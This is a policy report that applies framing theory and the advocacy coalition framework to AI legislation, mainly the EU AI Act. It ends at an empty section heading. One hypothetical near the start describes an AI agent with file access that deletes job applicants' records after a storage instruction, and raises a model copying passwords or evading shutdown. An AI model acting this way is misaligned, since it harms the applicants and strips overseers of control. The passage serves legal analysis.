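# How Competing Framings of AI Risk Enter and Harden in Legislation

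## Framings, advocacy coalitions and what makes a law last

Laws written specifically for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent. The European Union adopted its broad AI Act in 2024. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, but several states have written narrower laws. The people who drafted and fought over these texts disagreed about what makes AI dangerous. Some worried about a person losing a job or a loan because of a biased system. Others worried about a defective product, or a model so capable that it could cause deaths on a large scale. A statute has to specify whom it protects and who must comply, and those choices differ depending on which danger it addresses.

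For decades, political scientists have studied similar quarrels over air pollution, nuclear power and fisheries. Two of their tools are useful here. Research on framing is about how speakers present an issue. The advocacy coalition framework (ACF) is a theory of how groups with shared beliefs compete over years to turn those beliefs into policy.

### What a framing does

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A single sentence can do all four, though many do none. His example is American news during the cold war. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression and endorsed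 US support for the other side.

A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody. 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it. Entman also cites a survey closer to the AI case, in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

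Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. He also describes how a frame can become fixed in a term. Once most people accept a phrase such as "affirmative action", a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. Legislation strengthens this effect because when a legislature defines "high-risk system" or "frontier model", lawyers, regulators and companies all have to argue within that definition, even if they think it identifies the wrong danger.

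### Three accounts of the danger

Under the fundamental-rights framing, AI's main danger is harm to people's rights, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. The harm occurs when an organisation hands decisions about people to a system those people cannot question. Because the wrong is done to an individual, high average accuracy does not excuse it. Typical remedies are bans on certain uses, explanations of decisions, and a right to appeal to a human.

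The product-safety framing treats AI as a product that its maker should test and document before sale and monitor afterwards. It attributes harm to poor design or careless manufacture, treats the fault as negligence, and relies on the familiar remedies of standards, technical files and recalls. Risk-based regulation of this kind sorts systems into classes and applies stricter controls where the expected impact is greater. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) objects that this approach treats risk as a property of the system, and the technology as a stable object that regulators correct from outside. The objection has some force for software whose behaviour depends on where a customer installs it.

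Under the catastrophic-risk framing, the main danger is mass death or damage from the most capable models. This includes loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The cause is a developer who builds abilities faster than anyone learns to contain them, or a malicious user who obtains those abilities. The moral charge is recklessness towards everyone, and the remedy is a set of duties that a handful of companies must meet before releasing a model.

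| | Fundamental rights | Product safety | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The person a decision concerns, often as a member of a group | The user or a bystander | The public, including people who never used the system |
| Who bears the duty | Mainly the organisation that uses the system on people | The company that puts the product on the market | The developer of the most capable models |
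| When the law acts | Around each decision, with notice before and appeal after | Before sale, then through monitoring | During development and before release |
| What counts as evidence | Unequal outcomes, missing reasons, complaints | Test results, technical files, accident reports | Tests for dangerous abilities, computing power used in training, arguments about scenarios |

These are simplified types, and real statutes mix them. The AI Act, for example, covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that harm to health and safety is easier to measure than harm to rights, which involves abstract legal concepts such as human dignity. Catastrophic risk is hard to measure because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so lawmakers look for a proxy, and computing power is the obvious candidate. The 2023 US executive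 order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) criticise in *The Stories We Govern By* for equating the scale of computation with the scale of danger.

To see the differences, suppose a company licenses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants and to work as an agent in its network, with permission to read files and run commands. After a routine instruction to free up storage, the model deletes the records of every applicant it had ranked low.

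A lawyer using the rights framing sees applicants who have lost the evidence they need to prove discrimination. The lawyer thinks the employer owes them an answer and wants to know how often the model rejected women, older people or members of ethnic minorities. A product inspector sees a malfunction, asks for the test report and the logs, and checks whether the instructions warned against combining the two jobs. It is hard to say whose product it is, since the model's developer never sold a recruitment tool and the employer never thought of itself as a manufacturer. For somebody worried about catastrophe, the applicants barely matter compared with the fact that a model took a destructive step nobody had intended. That person would ask the developer whether a more capable version would also copy passwords or get around an attempt to shut it down.

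Each remedy leaves the other harms in place. An appeal procedure for applicants does not restrain the agent. A model that always accepts shutdown can still rank women below equally qualified men. A certificate issued before sale guarantees little about behaviour in a network the testers never saw.

### How the advocacy coalition framework works

Framing research explains how a text steers attention, but it explains less about why one account gets into a statute and stays there after its sponsors have left office. A theory of organised people, such as the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), is more useful for that. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the ACF in the 1980s, and their early work dealt mainly with American energy and environmental policy. Sabatier (2007) set out a revised version in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* written with Christopher Weible.

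The starting point is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory and the people who regularly try to influence policy on that topic there. Policymaking is so complicated that participants have to specialise to have any influence. They include legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and sometimes judges. Sabatier and Weible advise finding a subsystem's boundary by following the institutions that structure how people interact. By that method, AI policy in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento forms three overlapping subsystems.

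Participants hold beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs concern general questions, such as how to weigh liberty against equality or the state against the market. They come largely from childhood and hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs apply deep core beliefs to one policy area. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and who should govern. Secondary beliefs deal with details such as budgets, deadlines and particular instruments. Around Lake Tahoe, the two sides disagreed at the policy core level about whether to develop land or preserve it, but both might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes with severe erosion. In AI policy, the view that discrimination is the main danger is a policy core belief, while a preference for one computing threshold over another is a secondary belief.

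Weible and Nohrstedt's *The advocacy coalition framework* lists the hypothesis that a coalition will give up secondary parts of its belief system before it admits a weakness in the policy core. In an amended bill, then, a later deadline is normally a modest concession and a deleted duty is a serious one, although repeatedly postponing a deadline can end up having the same effect as deleting the duty.

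An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions to a non-trivial degree. Most policy subsystems contain one to five coalitions. Coalitions draw on money, information, public opinion, skilled leaders and supporters they can mobilise, but the clearest sign of a dominant coalition is how many of its members hold formal legal authority.

Coalitions stay apart because people screen out information that contradicts their beliefs and remember defeats better than victories. As a result, participants see their opponents as less trustworthy, more evil and more powerful than they probably are, a pattern known in the ACF as the devil shift. This draws allies closer together and makes it harder to talk to the other side. Policy brokers, by contrast, mainly try to keep conflict within tolerable limits and find some reasonable solution. Holding a particular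 office does not make someone a broker, so researchers have to establish who played that role in each dispute.

A change in the policy core is what the framework calls major policy change, and it can come about in four ways:

- An external shock starts outside the subsystem. The Iranian revolution of 1979 affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. A change of government could do the same to AI policy.
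- An internal shock is a disaster within the subsystem, such as the Santa Barbara oil spill. It casts doubt directly on the dominant coalition's own policies. A grave accident with a deployed AI model would qualify.
- Policy-oriented learning comes from experience and research. It may take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs.
- A negotiated agreement becomes possible when all sides find the present situation unacceptable and have no better place to take their case. The ACF literature calls this a "hurting stalemate".

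None of these is enough by itself, because some coalition has to exploit the opening, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that theory has little to offer on how coalitions do it. The fourth route looks especially hard for AI in the United States. A company that loses in a state legislature has less reason to settle, because it can sue or ask Congress to preempt the state law, which means overriding it with federal law.

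One of the framework's older hypotheses is that the policy core of a government programme will not change significantly while the coalition that created it stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. For an American state's AI law, this suggests two threats, a state election that removes the coalition from power and federal preemption.

Another hypothesis is that coalitions learn from each other more easily where accepted quantitative data exist. If that is right, the product safety framing has an advantage over the rights framing, since physical injuries are easier to count than injuries to dignity. But Weible and Nohrstedt found mixed results on learning across coalitions and describe learning as the part of the framework most in need of work.

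Edella Schlager argued in 1995 that the ACF gave too little reason to think that people with similar beliefs actually coordinate. Later studies of networks answered part of her objection. European scholars complained that the framework assumed a political system like America's, with many points of access, and Sabatier and Weible revised it in response. Scholars still dispute how much beliefs matter relative to self-interest. In a study of Swedish nuclear policy, Daniel Nohrstedt found politicians trading away some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. Similar trades seem likely in AI policy, where so much money is at stake.

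### A theory of old disputes and a new one

The ACF's main weakness here is that it was designed for mature policy areas, where people have argued for years and have settled views. Researchers using it are supposed to observe a subsystem for a decade or more. The period from 2018 to December 2026 is shorter than that, and legislators took up general-purpose models only partway through it.

*New issues on the agenda*, a conference draft by Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023), looks at an earlier stage of disputes by comparing four issues that were new to Swiss politics: pesticide risks, fracking for oil and gas, antimicrobial resistance and food waste. The researchers surveyed the organisations involved, and between 22 and 47 answered on each issue. They used respondents' ratings of general priorities, such as public health or market competitiveness, to measure policy core beliefs, and respondents'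 views on specific policy instruments to measure secondary beliefs. They then grouped organisations with similar answers, once for each kind of belief, and checked whether the two sets of groups matched.

Organisations often grouped differently on priorities than on policy instruments. On fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, six green and left-wing organisations stood apart from the rest in their priorities. Four opponents of a ban, including the company Celtique Energie and the Swiss People's Party, stood apart on instruments. No organisation belonged to both minorities. The groupings matched even less for food waste and antimicrobial resistance, which had each produced a subsystem of its own, than for pesticides and fracking, which the draft classed as issues that a mature subsystem had kept or absorbed.

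Ingold and colleagues expected organisations in mature subsystems to coordinate mostly with those who shared their beliefs, but they did not find this in either kind of subsystem. On food waste, for example, one group of 15 mainly business-minded organisations had 17 percent of the possible working ties with each other and 25 percent of the possible ties with the other camp.

*Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025), the published version, drops the pesticides case and keeps the other three. It concludes that beliefs in new subsystems are fragmented and that shared belief is only one reason organisations coordinate. Secondary matters, such as a common view of one instrument, can matter at least as much as the policy core. These findings call for caution because, without pesticides, the chapter has no mature case for comparison,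 and all its evidence comes from one small country with strong habits of consensus. The line between new and mature subsystems is also partly a matter of judgement, since the draft placed fracking in a mature subsystem and the chapter treats it as a case of a new one. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues ask for more rigorous comparison.

Still, the signs of a new subsystem that Ingold and colleagues list are useful: a new issue or a new framing of an old one, no policy output yet, and uncertainty about which level of government is responsible. By December 2026 the EU has a statute and has assigned responsibilities, so it has moved some way towards maturity. In the United States the question of who may regulate is still open. Earlier studies that Ingold and colleagues review suggest that when an existing subsystem absorbs a new issue, the old coalitions reappear in the new dispute, while an issue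 that creates its own subsystem tends to produce alliances of convenience. AI policy in Brussels may follow the first pattern, because the AI Act borrows so much from product-safety law, and American AI policy may follow the second, though this is only a reasonable guess.

### Who believes what

The digital-rights groups have a fairly settled position. Liberties, a European civil-liberties organisation, and two partner groups followed the AI Act from its proposal in 2021 and pressed for strong protection of fundamental rights and civic space. After the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024, the three groups judged it "far from a golden standard" for rights-based regulation.

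Consumer organisations and standards bodies mostly frame AI risk as a matter of product safety, focusing on defects, testing and redress. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the technical documents that manufacturers test against. This group is easy to overlook in a study of competing visions because it publishes little about the future of humanity, but its committees and procedures were running long before anyone proposed an AI law.

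Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three louder camps. For existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI wipes out humanity, they chose a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation. The institute expects a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity and wants an international "off switch" for its development. For accelerationism, they chose the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that more technology can solve any material problem and counts regulators among the obstacles. For critical AI scholarship, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants researchers to design technology with marginalised communities and to keep the option of not building it at all. Oldenburg and Papyshev read all three as sharing a kind of fatalism, because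 each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy.

Andreessen's text has all four of Entman's functions, but it presents stagnation and overregulation as the danger. This report therefore treats accelerationism as an opponent of the three framings of AI risk, not as a fourth. The comparison has limits, as its authors acknowledge. A single manifesto cannot represent a whole movement, and they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees, also notes how little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI.

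Developers are the hardest group to place. Some of their executives signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, which belongs to the catastrophic-risk framing. Critics suspect this is a tactic, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs their argument that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation, and so distracts from harm that AI is doing today. The paper replies that executives are prominent but far from alone in the debate, that companies in most markets lobby for self-regulation anyway, and that wider concern about risk strengthens the case for regulating now. The reply is convincing about motives in general, but only the history of a particular bill can show whether protection for job applicants was dropped in order to gain a rule about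 catastrophes.

Whether rights groups and AI-safety groups belong to one coalition is an open question. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US*, a conference paper that applies the ACF to the Biden years, finds two coalitions, one for minimal regulation and one for stricter controls. That division shows how much regulation people want but not which danger concerns them. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, instead divide participants into business and other non-state actors. Lake (2026), in the master's thesis *What Survives Legalisation*, applies the ACF to submissions to the EU's 2020 consultation. Sabatier and Weible describe a dispute that may fit better than these schemes. Recreational and commercial fishers in California united against marine protected areas, but they disagreed about what had caused the problem, and their coalition split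 into two wings. Supporters of AI regulation may be similarly divided, since they agree that the state should bind companies but can support the same bill for different reasons.

### Five tests of a lasting law

Throughout this report, we judge whether a framing lasted using our own measure rather than a published scale. The measure applies to legal duties because a framing can remain in a preamble long after it has stopped imposing duties on anyone.

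1. The duty is binding, so that a company that ignores it breaks the law. Voluntary commitments fail this test.
2. The duty is in force. Legislatures often choose a starting date well after adoption, and they can move it.
3. Someone can enforce it, whether a regulator, an attorney general or a private person with a right to sue.
4. It has survived an attempt at revision, such as a repeal bill, an amendment, a lawsuit or an effort at preemption. A duty that nobody has attacked is untested and does not pass.
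5. Other jurisdictions have copied it.

A framing counts as durable if its duties pass the first four tests. The fifth test, copying, measures how far the framing has spread and is the hardest to judge. Supporters of the AI Act hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the global standard. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, contrasts this with the possibility that the Act is one approach among several and that jurisdictions learn from each other more loosely and cooperatively. Because almost any resemblance could pass for influence under the second description, the test requires another legislature to enact substantially the same duty for the same kind of company, not just borrow the vocabulary.

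The yardstick measures only survival. A duty may last because it protects people well, or because it costs so little that no company bothers to fight it. The fourth test also requires judgement, and the ACF's levels of belief help with that. In the example of the company with the recruitment model, a statute might require employers to tell rejected applicants that a model took part in the decision. If lobbyists win an extra year before the duty starts, its supporters have lost something secondary. If they win an exemption for every employer that has a human sign off on the model's ranking, most applicants will never hear about the model, and the duty has failed the test even though its wording is still in the statute.

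## How the EU AI Act put rights concerns into product-safety law

The EU's rules for high-risk AI, which cover sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, started out as a list of ethical principles. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a group of experts from academia, industry and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. The voluntary guidelines, published in April 2019, set seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and non-discrimination. In 2024 the AI Act turned most of these requirements into legal duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of annual revenue for companies that ignore them. The Act used a type of law that the EU had developed for goods such as lifts and toys.

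### Why the Commission chose product-safety law

The Commission moved towards binding law in February 2020 with its White Paper on AI, which proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses and always counted recruitment as one. The White Paper also aimed to get more Europeans using AI, and the Act kept that aim. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act's first article puts the "uptake" of AI alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. They read the law partly as a bid for AI business.

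The Commission's April 2021 proposal followed the EU's existing product-safety scheme. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), this basis remained intact through negotiations with the European Parliament and the member states. The vocabulary changed more than the structure. References to fundamental rights joined the older references to ethical principles, and in places replaced them.

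One reason for the choice was legal. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and protecting fundamental rights is not enough on its own. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows laws that stop the internal market from splitting into national ones. Such laws must help goods and services move across borders, so the AI Act also limits the restrictions that member states can place on AI by themselves. Article 114 explains why the Act is a market law but not why it uses product-safety rules, since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same article and works quite differently.

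Product safety had the advantage of already having inspectors, procedures and a shared legal language before the EU had an AI law. Since 2008 the EU has had a common template for product laws, the New Legislative Framework. The legislature sets "essential requirements", technical committees work out the details, manufacturers show that they comply, and national inspectors police the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the AI Act's working terms, such as "placing on the market", "conformity assessment" and "CE marking", take their legal meaning from this framework.

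Data protection was a less attractive model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives people strong rights over their personal data, but its enforcement has been weak. Most cases against large technology companies go to the authority of the country where the company has its European base, and many have moved slowly. Product-safety law has its own system for coordinating national inspectors, which on paper avoids that bottleneck. It is hard to establish how much this influenced the Commission.

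Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so everyone else had to work from the template it chose. Rights groups and data protection authorities spent the next three years trying to add provisions to a product-safety law.

### What the Act requires for CV screening

Suppose a software firm develops a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs and sells it to employers. The Act calls the firm the provider and each employer a deployer, and it places most of the duties on the provider. This division is based on the assumption that one company builds a system for a particular purpose and another uses it, which general-purpose models later did not fit. The steps below follow the 2024 text as Kaminski and Selbst describe it, before a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties.

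The firm first works out whether its program is high-risk. Some systems qualify because they are products, or safety parts of products, already covered by their own EU safety law. Others qualify because their use appears in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. One is employment, which includes recruitment software. The Commission can add new uses within the eight areas without the full legislative procedure.

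A provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. Nobody checks this decision in advance, although the provider has to document it and register the system. Kaminski and Selbst see the exemption as a significant potential loophole because it rewards companies for putting a human into the process whether or not that human does anything useful. The CV firm probably can't use it, because it doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability looks very much like profiling.

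For risk management, the firm must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". It must test the program and use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. To look for bias, the firm may process data about people's ethnicity, which the GDPR normally restricts, if this is strictly necessary and the firm follows certain safeguards.

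Suppose the tests show that the program shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women with comparable experience. The Act sets no figure at which such a gap becomes unacceptable. The firm first decides whether the gap is acceptable, although discrimination law still applies and a court might disagree.

All of this goes into the technical documentation, which the firm must keep up to date and hold for the authorities for ten years. The program must log its operation automatically. The firm also writes instructions for employers covering the program's accuracy, its performance for particular groups and the amount of human supervision it needs. Employers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, and keep the logs, typically for at least six months. They must also inform applicants when a high-risk system has made a decision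 about them.

Words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently representative" are vague, and harmonised standards are supposed to make them specific. At the Commission's request, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing these standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities assume the provider meets the matching legal requirement unless they find otherwise. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. Without a standard, every provider has to work out its own way to prove that its system is good enough, and every assessor has to judge that proof from scratch. Following a standard is voluntary, but Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the main way companies comply.

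The committee missed its original 2025 target, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) found the standards still under development in January 2026. Even finished standards may not help with the gap between men and women. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that European standard-setters usually avoid hard normative questions. It expects the standards for the Act's accuracy requirement to prescribe procedures and leave the key choices to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the law. A standard on bias could easily do the same, requiring the firm to measure, record and justify the gap without specifying whether six percentage points is too many.

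Before selling the program, the firm must complete a conformity assessment. This is a check that its quality management, its documentation and its plan for monitoring the program after sale meet the Act's requirements. Who does the checking depends on the kind of system:

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| CV screening and most other uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | The provider itself |
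| Biometric systems that the Act permits | The provider, if it has followed published standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever that law names, often an outside body |

The data protection authorities had asked for outside assessment but did not get it. As a result, independent examiners often review AI that could injure someone but do not review most AI that could violate someone's rights. Kaminski and Selbst see this as a sign that the Act puts health and safety ahead of fundamental rights.

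The CV firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and enters the program in a public EU database. No public authority has to approve the program first. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this as a deliberate feature of the product-safety approach. Medicines, by contrast, cannot go on sale in the EU until a regulator has authorised them.

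Public enforcement comes after the sale, through the market surveillance authority that each member state must designate. If the firm discovers that its program endangers people's rights, it has to investigate and inform the authority. An employer who notices such a risk must also report it and stop using the program. The authority can demand the documentation and the training data, and order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the program. If the firm refuses, the authority can ban the program.

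A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that under this system the duties "that bite hardest are those you can audit". That seems right for the CV firm, because an inspector can see at once whether the file is missing but needs a theory of discrimination to judge whether the program is unfair.

### The rights rules that stand on their own

Some rights claims did become separate rules. The clearest are the bans in Article 5, which no amount of testing or paperwork can get around. The 2024 list covers:

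- subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime
- building face-recognition systems from scraped images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race or political opinion from biometric data
- live biometric identification by police in public places

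Companies that engage in a prohibited AI practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual revenue, the highest fine in the Act. Lawmakers also put the list of prohibited practices in the body of the law, where it is harder to amend than the list of high-risk uses in Annex III.

Kaminski and Selbst trace almost all the bans to news stories, such as those about Clearview AI, which scraped photographs of faces from the internet. If they are right, publicity about particular abuses advanced the rights framing more than its general principles did. In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2025) follows how rights protection rose and fell during the drafting, and finds that the bans were the most debated part of the Act, especially the one on live biometric identification. That ban ended up narrow, and doesn't apply to private companies or to police who identify people from recordings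 afterwards. Police can still use live identification to search for victims, respond to an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in certain serious crimes, if a court or an independent authority approves. Palmiotto objects that the Act gives suspects, migrants and asylum seekers weaker protection than other people.

Two further provisions go back to a June 2021 intervention by data protection regulators. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor complained that the Commission's proposal never mentioned the people whom AI systems affect, which they called a "blind spot". They wanted those people to have rights and remedies, including a right to an explanation. They also argued that the organisation using a system should sometimes have to assess the risks, because the developer cannot foresee every setting where it will be used.

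Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific harms it could cause them, and what they will do if those harms occur. They must then report the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to screen CVs must therefore do an assessment, but a private employer that doesn't provide public services can use the same program without one.

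In 2023 the European Parliament voted to require nearly all deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The final negotiations kept the requirement but exempted most of these deployers. Under the advocacy coalition framework, this was more than a secondary concession because it changed whom the law protects.

Article 86 is probably the most useful provision for an applicant whom the program has ranked low. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision about them rests on the output of a high-risk system. Its scope is still uncertain, and a court in Sofia has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it lets a mobile-phone customer find out how a company generated automated bills.

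Article 85 allows the applicant to complain to the market surveillance authority, which handles the complaint as part of its normal work. The Act gives the applicant no right to sue the provider, and only national law can provide a right to sue an authority that does nothing. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people can take both the company and the data protection authority to court. Many questions about data protection have reached the Court of Justice through those lawsuits. Kaminski and Selbst worry that far fewer cases about rights under the AI Act will get there.

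### Which demands survived the drafting

The Act includes a ban on emotion recognition at work but reflects much less of the wider hopes for democratic control of AI. One explanation is institutional filtering, the idea that EU law-making keeps demands that drafters can turn into enforceable duties and drops the others, whoever makes them. Lake's Leiden thesis tests this idea on position papers from the 2020 consultation on the White Paper.

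Of the 440 papers, the thesis keeps 326 and excludes the others because they were too short or not in English. A program then searched each sentence for set words and phrases. "Dignity" counted towards fundamental rights, for example, and "certification" towards standards. Explicit demands weighed more than descriptions. Grouping organisations with similar profiles produced six clusters:

- a rights cluster, in which non-governmental organisations wrote about 44 percent of the papers
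- an industry cluster concerned with proportionality and legal certainty, about 70 percent of it companies and business associations
- a technical-governance cluster, the largest, interested in standards, certification and risk assessment
- a medical and sectoral safety cluster
- an innovation and competitiveness cluster
- a mixed cluster with no dominant concern

Lake then ran the same word search on the White Paper and the final Act to compare the relative weight of their themes. Governance and regulation gained by far the most. Prohibitions and biometric surveillance also gained, while innovation and growth, liability, and general language about risk and safety declined. Lake concludes that beliefs phrased as workable duties persist, while broad values and strategic aims fade. Innovation, for instance, remains mainly in specific instruments such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies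 can test systems under supervision.

What happened to the rights claims fits this account quite well. The regulators who complained about a blind spot also made concrete requests, and some of these became articles of the Act. But the evidence in the thesis is weaker than its conclusion, because it measures correspondence between texts, as Lake acknowledges, and cannot show that any submission influenced the law. The Commission might have written much the same Act even if nobody had replied to the consultation.

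The comparison also favours the conclusion because almost any statute, which assigns duties, will contain more governance language than the policy paper before it, which discusses options. The word "regulation" counts towards the governance theme, and the AI Act refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout. Word-matching produces other odd results. In one of the thesis's own examples, a passing reference to the Catalan Competition Authority counts as a belief about competitive markets. According to the main text, about 9 percent of sentences express a belief, but an appendix implies that nearly half of the sentences in a typical paper matched a rule. The decline in safety language is also strange for a law built on product safety, and it suggests that the method picks up vocabulary better than legal structure.

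The thesis also ranks the six clusters by how their alignment with official policy changed between the White Paper and the Act. This ranking isn't safe to use, because a negative score means a loss of alignment in the text but closer alignment with the Act in the chart's caption.

The thesis has no category for catastrophic risk, so it cannot show whether such claims were missing from the consultation or present and filtered out. This is its most important gap for the wider question of which framing lasts. If institutions do filter claims, advocates of any of the three framings should do better with a draft duty that specifies who must comply and how compliance will be checked than with a persuasive account of the danger.

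### Do rights belong in a product law?

A rights claim can get into a statute and still work badly there. Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that product safety and fundamental rights are separate traditions of EU law with different structures, and that combining them can fail if the law does not account for the differences. They develop the argument through three themes from research on law and technology. The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than law. The "regulatory lens" is how a legal approach shapes what regulators see. Path dependence means that institutions tend to keep working as they were set up to work. In a 2023 working paper, Almada and Petit instead described the second theme as "a mismatch between means and ends". Another version of the paper warns that the Act could deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection.

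Rights do not fit easily into product-safety law. *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, points out that product rules specify in advance what a manufacturer must do, usually with quantities that are easy to measure. Courts work out the content of a right afterwards, as they hear arguments about what happened to particular people. A laboratory can establish whether a toy contains too much of a chemical, but whether a six-point gap between male and female job applicants amounts to discrimination depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons. Under EU law, the question is also normally whether someone has violated a right, so the idea of an "acceptable" level of violation is awkward.

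In plans from 2024, several member states chose existing agencies to enforce the Act, an example of path dependence. Finland planned to use ten market surveillance authorities, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point. Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency. Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which know far more about fundamental rights. Two applicants with the same complaint in different countries could therefore deal with officials who have very different training.

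In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski makes a broader criticism of the draft Act and several American proposals, asking what a law leaves out when it treats harms as risks to manage. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology and that the task is to fix it. An employer can therefore follow every step for the CV program without asking whether software should rank applicants at all.

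This kind of regulation is also designed around populations. A program that picks good candidates on average may still keep rejecting people who took several years out to care for a relative, and a test of overall accuracy can miss them. Harms that are hard to count tend to be left out of the calculation. Risk regulation seldom compensates the people it fails to protect. It can also hide political choices inside technical ones, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called the "science charade" in her work on toxic chemicals. If a standards committee ever set an acceptable gap between men and women, it would be making a political choice of this kind.

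Kaminski thinks that risk regulation may in many ways be a good enough fit for AI. It can also be strict, as when American regulators keep new medicines and nuclear reactors out of use until someone has shown that they are safe. Much of the criticism therefore applies to the lighter version that lawmakers have chosen for AI. That version also makes little use of compulsory kill switches or of thresholds at which an operator must shut a system down. Those measures matter more for loss of control than for CV screening.

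The best reply to these critics is that product-safety law gave rights claims an enforcement system. The AI Act was never meant to protect rights by itself. Kaminski and Selbst cite Eike Graef and Paul Nemitz, who argue that the EU designed its digital laws to complement one another. The GDPR and discrimination law already give the rejected applicant rights, but the applicant usually lacks evidence because the test results and training data belong to the software firm. The Act requires the firm to document how its program treats different groups, and Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain that documentation when their work requires it. An equality body could use it to show that a pattern of rejections was not due to chance.

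The Commission can refuse a harmonised standard that deals inadequately with fundamental rights and write its own specifications instead, which is a reply to the complaint that private committees will decide what rights mean. In 2024 the Court of Justice also held, in a case about public access to harmonised standards, that these standards form part of EU law. The Commission's power is a real check only if the Commission uses it, and Kaminski and Selbst doubt that it has as much reason as a court to reject a weak standard on rights grounds.

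The reply is convincing on evidence but much less so on remedies. The applicant cannot see the file and has to hope that an authority will ask for it and act on it. A proposed directive on AI liability would have harmonised some of the rules on claims for damages, but the Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025. The reply also depends on the file existing, and the Act does not oblige the CV firm to compile one until the high-risk duties apply.

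## How catastrophic risk entered the EU AI Act through general-purpose models

Unlike a CV-screening program, which has one purpose, a large language model can rank applicants, draft contracts or look for security holes in software. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and contained no rules for such general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act* page still describes the law as covering "specific uses of AI". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that Parliament and the member states, acting through the Council of the EU, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. The catastrophic-risk framing entered the Act through the duties in that chapter that apply only to the most capable models.

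### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

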